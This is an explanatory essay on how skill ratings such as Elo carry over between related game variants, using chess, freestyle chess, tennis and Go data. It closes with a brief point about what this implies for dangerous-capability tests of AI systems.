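# When Skill Ratings Fail to Transfer Between Closely Related Games, and What This Means for Dangerous-Capability Tests

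## What a rating measures and what it means for it to carry over

A skill rating is a number estimated from a player's past results and used to predict how they will do against other players. Most ratings come from one version of a game, but people often use them to predict results in another version, and those predictions can be wrong. In June 2025 the organisers of freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before each game, published their first rating list. Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion at the time, ranked 26th, 21 places below his rank in ordinary chess (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*, 2025). A drop like that can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires knowing what the rating is calculated from.

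### The Elo rating

The best-known skill rating is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. It has since spread to football, tennis, college rankings and the comparison of language models.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, started from the fact that the stronger player does not always win, because players have good days and bad ones. He assumed that each player's performances follow a bell curve around that player's average, and he made the standard deviation of this curve, set at 200 points, the main unit of the rating scale. About two thirds of a player's performances then fall within 200 points of the average, so a player whose average is 200 points lower will still sometimes perform better.

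The quantity that the rating predicts is the expected score. A chess win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the expected score is the average number of points per game that a player should collect over many games against a given opponent. If the player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the usual modern formula, as Ismail gives it in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (2023), is

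E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Suppose a player rated 1800 meets one rated 1600. Then B − A is −200, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Elo's bell curves give the same figure. The difference between two performances varies more than either performance alone, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. A 200-point lead is 0.71 standard deviations, so the stronger player should come out ahead about 76% of the time. Because a draw counts as half a point, an expected score of 0.76 is not quite the same as a 76% chance of winning. A player can score 76 points in 100 games with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, or with 76 wins and 24 losses.

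After the game both ratings move, by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings react. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. With K at 20, the 1800 player gains 4.8 points for a win, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. The 1600 player's changes are the mirror image. If the favourite really does average 0.76 in such games, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays roughly where it is. If not, it drifts until the predictions fit the results.

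The claim that one number per player is enough to predict every pairing needs an argument, and the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) give one. If one player scores 75% against typical opposition (odds of 3 to 1) and another scores 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1), dividing the first odds by the second gives 2 to 1, so the first player should score about 67% against the second. An Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of such odds. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and every 200 points by a little over three. Rating gaps therefore add up, so a player 200 points above someone who is 200 points above a third player should score 91% against that third player.

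Results between real players may not fit these sums. The sums fail, for instance, when results are intransitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. The basic formula also ignores who has the white pieces, although White does better at every level, and it treats all players as equally erratic. An article on Lichess, a free chess server, describes both of these faults, drawing on the statistician Mark Glickman.

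The formula also works in reverse, converting a score into a rating. In Ismail's worked example, a player who scores 1.5 points in two games against opponents with an average rating of 2700 has performed like a player rated 2891. The formula gives no rating for a player who wins every game, because a higher rating would always fit the results better. FIDE's tables handle this case by assigning a notional lead of 800 points over the opponents' average. Similarly, a test that a player passes completely gives only a lower bound on the player's strength, not an estimate.

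### Why a rating belongs to its pool

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Elo described the numbers attached to any given level of skill as "entirely arbitrary".

Suppose two chess clubs never play each other. One is full of beginners and the other of strong tournament players, and each starts all its members at 1500. If everyone has the same K, one member gains exactly the points another loses, so the average in both clubs stays at 1500. After a year, each club has someone rated 1600. In the first club, that is a beginner somewhat better than the other beginners, while in the second it is a strong player somewhat better than the other strong players, who would beat the beginner almost every time. Both ratings are correct in the sense that each accurately predicts results within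 its pool, the set of opponents against whom the player earned the rating.

*Chess rating systems*, a guide by the chess server Lichess, explains that ratings compare players only within one pool, even if other pools use the same formula. The University at Buffalo course notes put Chess.com ratings more than 200 points above FIDE's overall. They also mention Elo ratings for American football, in which the Buffalo Bills stood at 1704. Ken Regan, who teaches the course and has a FIDE rating of 2372, adds that the difference is no reason to think a chess master outranks the Bills.

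*Killer Bloodgood*, a post on the United States Chess Federation's forum, describes a stranger case. Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner, was rated 1873 in 1977. Between 1994 and the end of the decade, Bloodgood played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments, and by the end of 1996 had reached 2712, one of the highest ratings in the country. People still dispute whether Bloodgood manipulated the rating system. Either way, the prison games could show only how Bloodgood compared with the other players in them.

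To put two pools of players on the same rating scale, we need games between players from each pool. Elo's example is the 1972 Brazilian championship, where six of the nineteen players already had international ratings, averaging about 2318. Those six outscored the field by a margin equivalent to about 102 rating points, which put the tournament average at 2216. From that, Elo could calculate a rating for each of the other thirteen. The method assumes that the six played about as well as their ratings predicted. If they all played worse than that, the other thirteen ratings come out too high.

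### How one game can differ from another

A variant is a game or test that keeps most of another's rules but changes something. There are five kinds of change, and distinguishing them matters because they may require different skills.

Two related games may have different starting positions. In freestyle chess, the 960 possible set-ups make memorised openings almost useless. Nineteenth-century masters also changed the starting position when they gave weaker opponents odds, which meant that the master began without a pawn, a knight or even a rook. The rules may differ, if a piece moves in a new way or a particular move becomes illegal. Freestyle chess also needs a small rule change so that castling works from unfamiliar squares. Time or other resources, such as a computer program's processing power, may differ. Rapid and blitz chess have the same rules as the slow game but allow much less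 time to think, and FIDE (2026) publishes separate ratings for them. The interface may differ, as when a player switches from a wooden board to a screen. The opponents may also differ while everything else stays the same.

Many real comparisons mix these changes. A tournament rating and an online blitz rating differ in time control, interface and player pool, so if the two disagree, no one can tell from the numbers alone which change is responsible.

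No one can work out the effect of a variant from the rating formula either. Elo asked how large a rating difference would justify giving away a knight in the old odds games, and concluded that theory could not answer the question. Answering it would take long experimental matches between equal players and between unequal ones, with and without the odds, and each match would need at least 30 games for a reliable result.

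### Level, order and spread

"The rating carries over" can mean three things. Level transfer means players perform about as well in the variant as in the original, in absolute terms. Order transfer means players who rank higher in the original also rank higher in the variant. Spread transfer means the gaps between players are about as large in the variant as in the original.

The table shows how many chess problems each of five invented players solves out of 100 in the original game and 100 in each of three variants. In each variant, one kind of transfer fails and the other two hold.

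| Player | Original | Level fails | Order fails | Spread fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 90 | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| Boris | 80 | 50 | 90 | 72 |
| Carla | 70 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Deniz | 60 | 30 | 80 | 68 |
| Emil | 50 | 20 | 60 | 66 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Gap, first to last | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Rank correlation with original | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

In the column where level fails, everyone solves 30 fewer problems. Ana is still the best of the five by the same margin, but she is now a mediocre solver. Where order fails, the same five scores go to different people. Where spread fails, Ana still leads, but by so little that it hardly matters which of the five you pick.

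Level and spread here describe the whole group. One player's level can change a lot while the group's average stays the same, as when Carla's falls from 70 to 50 in the reshuffled column. Each player's row shows how that player's level changed.

The table uses problems solved because Elo ratings could not show the first kind of failure. If the five had earned ratings by playing one another, first in the original and then in a variant where they all played equally badly, the two lists of ratings could have been identical. A higher rating also does not necessarily mean better play. In August 2026, ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026) gave Nodirbek Abdusattorov 2762 in classical chess and 2818 in blitz, but this does not show that Abdusattorov finds better moves with less time. Measuring a player's level requires a standard outside the pool of rated players. The University at Buffalo notes use a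 strong chess program, and count how often a player picks the program's first choice or how much value the player's moves give away on average.

Order and spread are easier to get from ratings, provided that the same players appear on both lists. A 200-point gap means an expected score of 76% for the stronger player in any pool whose ratings fit its results, but ratings don't always fit. In March 2024 FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a player rated 1600 moved to 1760 and one rated 1400 moved to 1640. The gap between them shrank from 200 points to 120, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 76% to 67%, although neither player's skill had changed. The statistician Jeff Sonas had proposed to FIDE that it compress a 1000-point range into 600 points because the old ratings had become poor predictors below 2000. According to *FIDE Adds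 Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players*, the aim was to change the spacing between players but keep their order. Narrower gaps in a variant may likewise reflect how someone set up the scale.

### Rank correlation

Researchers usually sum up order transfer in a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the other upside down, and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The commonest version, Spearman's, takes each player's change of rank, squares it and adds up the squares. For n players the correlation is

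1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the column where order fails, Ana falls from first to third, Boris rises from second to first, Carla falls from third to fifth, Deniz rises from fourth to second and Emil rises from fifth to fourth. The changes are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14. With five players, Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/120, or 0.3. Kendall's correlation is based on pairs of players. Six of the ten pairs keep their order and four switch, which gives (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. The two measures seldom agree exactly, so a figure from one should not be compared directly with a figure from the other.

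In the other two variants the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though everyone has become much worse in one and the differences between players have nearly vanished in the other. A high rank correlation is evidence only about the order of players, and with few players it is weak evidence even of that. Five players can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Noise, by contrast, makes rankings agree less than the underlying skills do, so the reliability of a rating (the share of its variation that reflects real differences in skill) also matters.

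The same distinctions apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers and governments rely on these tests to judge what a system could do once people use it with other tools, more time or different safeguards. Each of those changes creates a variant of the original test. Even if the systems' ranking stays the same under such a change, it doesn't show whether any of them can cause the harm, because that depends on their level of ability.

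## When theory predicts that a ranking will hold in a new variant

Two versions of a game usually reward mostly the same skills, but each also rewards some skill of its own. A simple statistical model based on this predicts how often a player who leads in one version will be behind in the other. Even when skill in the two versions is highly correlated, the model predicts that players of similar skill will often swap places.

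### The shared-skill model

The model splits a player's measured rating into three parts:

rating in the original = shared skill + skill specific to the original + noise

rating in the variant = shared skill + skill specific to the variant + noise

A player's shared skill is the same number in both lines. The other parts differ, and the model treats them all as independent of one another, so only shared skill makes the two ratings rise and fall together. If specific skill varies equally in both versions, and noise does too, the correlation between the ratings is

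correlation = V(shared) / (V(shared) + V(specific) + V(noise))

where V is the variance across players (the square of the standard deviation). Statisticians call these three quantities variance components.

Ignoring noise for now, if skill in each version has a standard deviation of 300 points, its variance is 90,000. If 81,000 of that is shared between the versions and 9,000 is specific to each, the correlation between skill in one version and skill in the other is 0.9.

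Suppose Ana is 100 points better than Boris in the original. Part of her lead probably comes from skill that the variant doesn't reward, so the best guess for her lead in the variant is 0.9 × 100, or 90 points. The error in predicting each player's skill in the variant has a standard deviation of 300 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 131 points. For the gap between two players, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 185 points. Boris is the better player in the variant if Ana's lead falls more than 90 points, or 0.49 standard deviations, short of the prediction, which happens about 31% of the time.

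With a correlation of 0.99, the predicted lead is 99 points and the uncertainty is only 60 points, so the chance of a reversal drops to about 5%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Correlation between variants | 100 points ahead | 200 points ahead | 400 points ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 32% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

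*Chance that the better player in the original is the weaker one in the variant*

A reversal rate of 31% is compatible with a correlation of 0.9 because the correlation describes the whole pool, in which two players picked at random are about 340 points apart on average. Only about 14% of all pairs swap places. People who consult a ranking often care about players near each other on the list, and those pairs are the most likely to swap.

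The table assumes that skills follow bell curves and that we know exactly how skilled both players are in the original. With real ratings, a measured lead of 100 points corresponds on average to a smaller true lead, so reversals are more common than the table shows. Like a rank correlation, this correlation doesn't measure level or spread.

Tennis researchers use this model to compare playing surfaces. *Beyond Match Results* (Hu and Wang, 2026) models a player's ability on hard, clay or grass courts as overall skill plus an adjustment for the surface. It also lets the same difference in ability affect results more on one surface than on another, so spread can change separately from order. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (Leonelli, 2026) estimates the correlation between surfaces at 0.90, using 143,383 men's matches. The invented figure in Ana's case is therefore realistic for a change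 as familiar as moving from clay to grass.

Leonelli also measured how much the top players overlapped between surfaces, ranking 199 players by their career peaks. About 60% of the top tenth on hard courts were also in the top tenth on clay. The overlap was 65% for hard courts and grass, and 50% for clay and grass. With a correlation of 0.9, the shared-skill model predicts about 69% for every pair. That is within Leonelli's margin of error for the two pairs that include hard courts, but too high for clay and grass. Some surfaces are probably more alike than others, which a single correlation for all three doesn't capture.

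### How noise hides transfer

A new variant often has few recorded games, so its ratings are noisy. In a pool where true skill has a standard deviation of 300 points, ratings with a typical error of 100 points have a reliability of 90,000/100,000, or 0.9. If the typical error is 245 points, reliability falls to 0.6. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what this does to a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in original × reliability in variant)

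Suppose the two versions require exactly the same skill, so the true correlation is 1. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the observed correlation is √0.54, or about 0.73. Someone who took that number at face value would conclude that the variant tests a partly different skill, when the correlation is low because too few games of the variant have been played.

*Accounting for Experimental Noise* shows why in a short derivation. Independent errors cancel out on average when we measure how two quantities vary together, but they still add to how much each varies by itself. The correlation divides the shared variation by the individual variation, so it shrinks. The effect also appears in real data. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers took psychological tests with plenty of data and repeatedly recalculated the correlations from smaller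 samples. The less reliable the samples, the weaker the tests' relationship appeared.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities should recover the true correlation, but the result can be unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Collecting more games in the variant is safer than relying on the correction.

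### Selecting top players and copying old ratings

A correlation also falls when researchers look only at strong players. In the shared-skill model with a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of skill is 300 points among all players but about 123 among the top tenth in the original game. The uncertainty about how each player will do in the variant is still 131 points, so the correlation among these players is only about 0.65. The relationship between the two games is unchanged. The correlation is lower because more pairs of players are close in skill, and Ana's chance of falling behind Boris is still 31% if both are in the top tenth.

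Such selection has occurred in chess, where FIDE for years listed only players rated at least 2200 (*Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*). The German federation listed all its tournament players, whose ratings averaged 1387 with a standard deviation of 389 (*Playing off the curve*). If those ratings followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 2200 would leave fewer than 2% of the players and reduce a correlation of 0.9 across the full list to about 0.56. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the two lists and found that even basic results, such as how fast players decline with age, depended on which list was used. Correlations from elite tournaments and from open online pools are therefore not directly comparable.

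Copying old ratings inflates the correlation between ratings in the original game and the new variant. If organisers start each player in the variant at their rating in the original, the two lists have a correlation of exactly 1 before anyone has played a game of the variant.

This artificial agreement fades slowly. Suppose a player's copied rating is 100 points too high for the variant, and K, which sets how fast ratings change, is 20. Against opponents of the player's true strength, the player's expected score is 0.64 but the average result is 0.5, so the rating falls by about 2.8 points a game at first. After ten games, about 75 of the 100 surplus points remain. Even if skill in the variant were unrelated to skill in the original, two such lists would have a correlation above 0.9 after everyone had played ten games.

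The two lists contain the same errors, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that shared errors can raise a correlation, while independent ones lower it. A fair test would use ratings calculated from the variant's games alone, or ratings taken after players have played enough of those games that the starting values no longer matter.

### When strength depends on the opponent

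So far, each player has had a single skill level in each version of the game. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that a player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors would all get the same Elo rating. The ratings would predict an even match between any two of them, even though the winner is certain.

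Most games mix skill with such cycles, and Balduzzi and colleagues give a way to separate the two. Suppose Ana scores 76% against Boris, Boris scores 76% against Carla, and Carla scores 57% against Ana. Their method first converts each score into the rating gap that would predict it, which gives 200, 200 and 50 points. Each player's rating is the average of their gaps to all three players, counting zero for the gap to themselves. Ana's rating is (0 + 200 − 50)/3, or 50, Boris's is 0, and Carla's is −50. The cyclic part is whatever these ratings leave unexplained.

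| Pairing | Gap implied by results | Gap between ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana over Boris | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Boris over Carla | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Carla over Ana | 50 | −100 | 150 |

The results are thus the sum of a modest ranking (Ana, then Boris, then Carla) and a rock-paper-scissors cycle that shifts each pairing by 150 points. The ratings alone predict that Ana will score 64% against Carla, but she actually scores 43%. One number per player can predict every pairing correctly only if the cyclic part is zero for every group of three.

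Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on three Go programs that earlier researchers had found to form a cycle. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo won 70% of its games against another version. The second version won essentially every game against the third program, Zen, and Zen won 60% against the first. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. A system that added two numbers per program to describe its style gave the right favourite in all three.

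Cycles also make ratings depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that unless the cyclic part is zero, different schedules can lead to different final ratings, however many games people play. If Ana and Carla never meet, Ana's rating settles 200 points above Boris's and 400 above Carla's. If Ana and Boris never meet, Ana finishes last, 250 points below Boris and 50 below Carla, although everyone plays just as before. A variant that attracts different opponents, or pairs them differently, can therefore reorder a ranking even if it requires exactly the same skills.

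This problem resembles the first one, because each opponent is like a slightly different variant of the game. Strang (2020), in *The Network HHD*, analysed models in which results depend on the competitors' traits. Competition was less cyclic when a competitor's performance against one opponent was more closely correlated with its performance against another. Shared skill thus keeps a ranking more stable when opponents change, much as it does when the rules change.

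### Where cycles are common

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that cycles are common among middling strategies but rare among the best and the worst. A plot of the game with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width would therefore look like a spinning top. They reason that middling players can have many different styles, each good against some of the others, whereas the best players have few weaknesses for a rival to exploit and there are few ways to lose to everyone.

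They proved that some of these cycles are enormous. Two Go programs could use their early moves as a code to tell each other their identification numbers. Both would then look up in a table which of them should win, and the other would resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through every program. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits of such messages, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof is of little help in understanding the cycles that affect real rankings.

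Their experiments are more relevant. For most of nine real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and how it made random choices, and they included some players that tried to lose. They then found a mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, removed everyone in it as a group, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. The largest groups came from the middle of the strength range, as the spinning top predicts. Blotto, a game mainly of interest to theorists, did not show this shape.

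If this pattern holds generally, the choice of opponents should affect the rankings of middling players more than those of the best players. But top players can still be highly exploitable when cycles among them are rare, meaning that they lose heavily to the opponent best suited to beating them. Researchers have since trained otherwise weak Go programs to beat a superhuman one.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human chess, using more than a billion games from Lichess and another free server. They found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and suggested that this may be why many players get stuck there. They compared rating bands rather than individual players, so a cycle meant that one band outscored a second, the second outscored a third, and the third outscored the first.

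Two features of this method could contribute to the peak in cycles. Neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead. And when two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction, which cannot create a cycle by itself. These gaps are more likely at the extremes, where there are fewer players, and the peak in cycles coincides with the peak in the number of players. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often three individual people form a cycle.

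### Transitive games that Elo still gets wrong

Elo can fit badly even when there are no cycles. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) distinguish transitive games from additive ones. A game is transitive if, whenever A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. It is additive if the rating gap between A and C also equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, as Elo's formula requires. If Ana scored 64% against Carla instead of 43%, the results among the three players would be transitive, but Elo's formula would predict a score of 91% for Ana.

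Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a game is transitive. Suppose player A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since A tends to beat everyone. But in a round robin with one game per pairing, B averages 1.40 points and A only 1.10, so Elo ranks B higher. Which of them should rank higher depends on whether the ranking is meant to predict who wins when they play each other or who scores more points against the whole field.

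Bertrand and colleagues address this by giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. Consistency stretches or shrinks the gaps in strength, so a consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. However, *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) contains a four-player transitive game in which both Elo and the strength numbers put the second and third players in the wrong order.

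Bertrand and colleagues tested their method on more than 4.7 million games between strong Lichess players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. It looked less transitive when they included pairs with fewer games, which suggests that some apparent cycles were noise. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, was less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is consistent with the spinning top theory, which predicts few cycles among elite players like these.

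A poor fit may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games break Elo's assumptions, but that Elo and similar systems still predicted the next result better than more complex ones in chess, tennis, Go, Scrabble and StarCraft. A likely reason is that complex systems must estimate more numbers from the same games. The test kept the game and the player pool the same, so it shows that a simple rating can work well in the game and pool where a player earned it. It doesn't show how well that rating predicts results in a variant.

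## Chess ratings compared across starting positions and time limits

Many chess players have one rating for slow games and others for fast ones, and since June 2025 some have another for games that start from a shuffled position. Comparing these ratings shows how far they carry over between versions of a game that people play seriously, although the versions usually differ in more than one way.

### The first freestyle ratings

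Former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed freestyle chess, also known as Chess960, in 1996. A random draw decides the order of White's back-rank pieces, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then six squares for the queen, then ten ways to place the knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks can fill the last three squares in only one order, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

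*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports that top players often follow known analysis for the first 15 to 20 moves of classical chess, the slow game from the usual starting position. Almost none of that analysis helps in freestyle chess, which begins from a shuffled position. If memorised openings explained much of the difference between players, the freestyle ranking should be very different from the classical one.

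The first freestyle rating list covered 578 players and five events. Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen finally hits 2900 rating* (2025) lists two events in Weissenhaus and one each in Singapore, Paris and Karlsruhe. The Spectator's *Freestyle* (2025) describes Karlsruhe as one of very few freestyle events open to players of all levels. Most of the 578 players must therefore have joined the list through Karlsruhe, which had nine rounds, so they had played at most nine games each.

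Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player in classical chess, also led the freestyle list, followed by Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. TarjeiJS noted that this matched the classical order, but the official classical list of 1 June had Arjun Erigaisi third and Caruana fourth (*June 2025 FIDE Ratings*, 2025). Caruana regained third place in July (*July 2025 FIDE Ratings*, 2025). The table shows the six players in the freestyle top 30 whose ratings differed most between the June freestyle and classical lists.

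| Player | Freestyle rank | Classical rank | Freestyle rating | Classical rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Magnus Carlsen | 1 | 1 | 2909 | 2837 |
| Vincent Keymer | 6 | 22 | 2766 | 2730 |
| Aravindh Chithambaram | 22 | 11 | 2707 | 2749 |
| Nodirbek Abdusattorov | 23 | 6 | 2702 | 2767 |
| Gukesh Dommaraju | 26 | 5 | 2701 | 2776 |
| Maxime Vachier-Lagrave | 27 | 19 | 2700 | 2736 |

Carlsen's freestyle rating started at 2830, his classical rating at the time. Press reports give no starting values for anyone else, but 23 of the top 30 players had a freestyle rating within 25 points of their classical one. The numbers on an Elo scale are arbitrary, so a list calculated from freestyle games alone could have centred on any value. The organisers therefore almost certainly started the other players from their classical ratings too, or used opponents' classical ratings to calculate each player's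 first rating. Either method builds in agreement between the lists, and nine games are too few to remove much of that agreement.

### How closely the two lists agree

Among the top 30 freestyle players, the freestyle ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by classical rating on 1 June. Gukesh and Abdusattorov account for almost half of the disagreement between the two rankings, and without them the correlation rises to 0.81.

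Copied ratings raise the 0.65 figure, while the small number of games and the narrow range of skill among elite players lower it. The published top 30 also leaves out anyone who ranked lower. Wei Yi, ninth in classical chess, is not on the list, and the list doesn't show whether Wei had bad results or had not played. The published ratings are not enough to correct for all of this, so 0.65 describes these 30 players but is a poor estimate of how closely the underlying skills are related.

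Classical rankings also change with time. For the top 20 classical players in December 2026, the correlation between their order then and their order in June 2025 is only 0.55. This group is smaller and differently selected, but it shows that elite rankings can shift this much without any change of game. The freestyle list included games from as early as February 2024, so some of its disagreement with the June 2025 classical list could reflect changes in form. By late 2026 Gukesh's classical rating had fallen to 2710, close to his freestyle rating of 2701 from 18 months earlier. His freestyle results may have been an early sign of decline, or this may be a coincidence.

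The gaps between players are nearly the same in freestyle and classical chess, except for Carlsen's lead. The range from Nakamura, in second place, to the lowest-rated of the 30 players was 138 points in freestyle and 137 in classical. Carlsen led Nakamura by 91 points in freestyle and 33 in classical, which correspond to expected scores of 63% and 55%. Copying ratings from one list to the other would preserve the gaps as well as the order, so this is weak evidence that the spread of ratings transfers.

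By early 2026 the freestyle ratings had changed somewhat. McGourty (2026), in *Carlsen Does It Again*, lists 13 players with both kinds of rating, and the rank correlation between the two ratings is about 0.6. Levon Aronian had climbed from 2737 to 2786. Hans Niemann was still at 2722, despite playing in a Las Vegas event in July 2025 that the organisers had said they would count. Either Niemann's gains and losses cancelled out or the list was incomplete.

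### The 2026 world championship

Wesley So won FIDE's Fischer random world championship in 2019, and Nakamura won it in 2022. The next one, in February 2026, was the first under the freestyle name. *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship* (Behrend, 2026) reports that Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final. The event used rapid time limits. FIDE (2026) gave each player 10 minutes in the opening round-robin and 25 in the knockout matches, plus a few seconds per move. The event therefore differed from classical chess in its time limit as well as its starting position.

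The table compares the final places with three sets of ratings from shortly before the event. The freestyle figures come from McGourty and, for Caruana, Erigaisi and Sindarov, from Chess Rankings' *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026* (2026).

| Place | Player | Freestyle | Classical | Rapid |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Carlsen | 2887 | 2840 | 2832 |
| 2 | Caruana | 2809 | 2795 | 2727 |
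| 3 | Abdusattorov | 2697 | 2751 | 2703 |
| 4 | Keymer | 2780 | 2776 | 2627 |
| 5 | Niemann | 2722 | 2725 | 2646 |
| 6 | Erigaisi | 2732 | 2775 | 2741 |
| 7 | Aronian | 2786 | 2729 | 2731 |
| 8 | Javokhir Sindarov | 2718 | 2726 | 2727 |
| | Rank correlation with places | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Classical ratings predicted the finishing places best, and rapid ratings hardly predicted them at all, even though the games were rapid. These differences mean little with only eight players. For example, leaving out Abdusattorov, who had the lowest freestyle rating and came third, raises the freestyle figure to 0.75, about the same as the classical one.

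The freestyle ratings predicted Carlsen's score slightly better. They predicted about 10.2 points from his 15 games, the classical ratings predicted 9.1, and he scored 10. Luck can easily change a score over 15 games by more than a point, so this doesn't settle which rating was better either.

The same players had finished in a very different order at a freestyle event in South Africa two months earlier. McGourty reports that the top three after the round-robin there were the players who took the bottom three places in the championship. Aronian won in South Africa, beating Carlsen in the final, then came seventh in the February championship and blamed two months without practice. Results at the Karlsruhe open were similarly unpredictable. Carlsen won all nine games in 2025, although The Spectator put his expected score against such opponents in ordinary chess at about seven. In 2026 he was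 in the group behind the two leaders, according to FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*.

### Classical, rapid and blitz

In three samples of blitz tournaments, with five minutes per player, results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings, a correlation of at most 0.9. Fast play also narrowed the gaps between players, though less among stronger ones, so the ranking of players carried over to blitz better than the size of the gaps between them.

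Rankings can look much less stable among elite players. The eight championship players' classical and rapid ratings have a rank correlation of only 0.38. Much of the disagreement comes from Keymer, who had the third-highest classical rating of the eight but the lowest rapid rating, 149 points below his classical one. Yet he tied for second in the championship's opening stage, the faster of the two. Elite players may play few rated rapid games in a year, so a rapid rating can lag well behind current skill.

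Rating levels are even harder to compare. Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) collected the games of 25 grandmasters on Lichess for *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2854 in blitz and 3055 in bullet, which allows only a minute or two for the whole game. Each rating is relative to its own pool of players, so the 201-point difference doesn't measure a difference in the quality of their moves.

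Lichess starts every new account at 1500 in each format, so any agreement between its ratings comes from the games. Other organisations use a player's ratings in some formats to set their first rating in another. On its online server, FIDE takes a new member's first rating from its over-the-board list for the same time limit or a longer one. US Chess (2025) averages a player's ratings in other formats, weighting each by the number of games it counts as. An over-the-board rating at regular speed counts as at most ten games, and most others as at most five.

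The shared-skill model supports those low weights, even for ratings that may rest on hundreds of games. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 300 points and blitz and classical skill have a correlation of 0.9. Even someone who knew a player's blitz skill exactly would be uncertain about the player's classical skill by 131 points. About six classical games against equal opponents, without draws, would leave roughly the same uncertainty. Thousands more blitz games would not reduce it, because the remaining uncertainty is about skill specific to classical chess.

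Any system that merges the formats into one rating has more games to work from, and so less noise, but it must predict the same score for a pair of players at every speed. One example is the Universal Rating System, which gives each player a common rating for classical, rapid and blitz. Kenneth Regan credits it to Jeff Sonas and Mark Glickman in an interview with Krunic (2024), *Will it become fair enough?* In June 2026, ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026) listed Nakamura and Caruana level at 2792 in classical chess, with Nakamura 57 points ahead in blitz. These ratings predict an even classical match and a 58% score for Nakamura in blitz, and no common rating can predict both.

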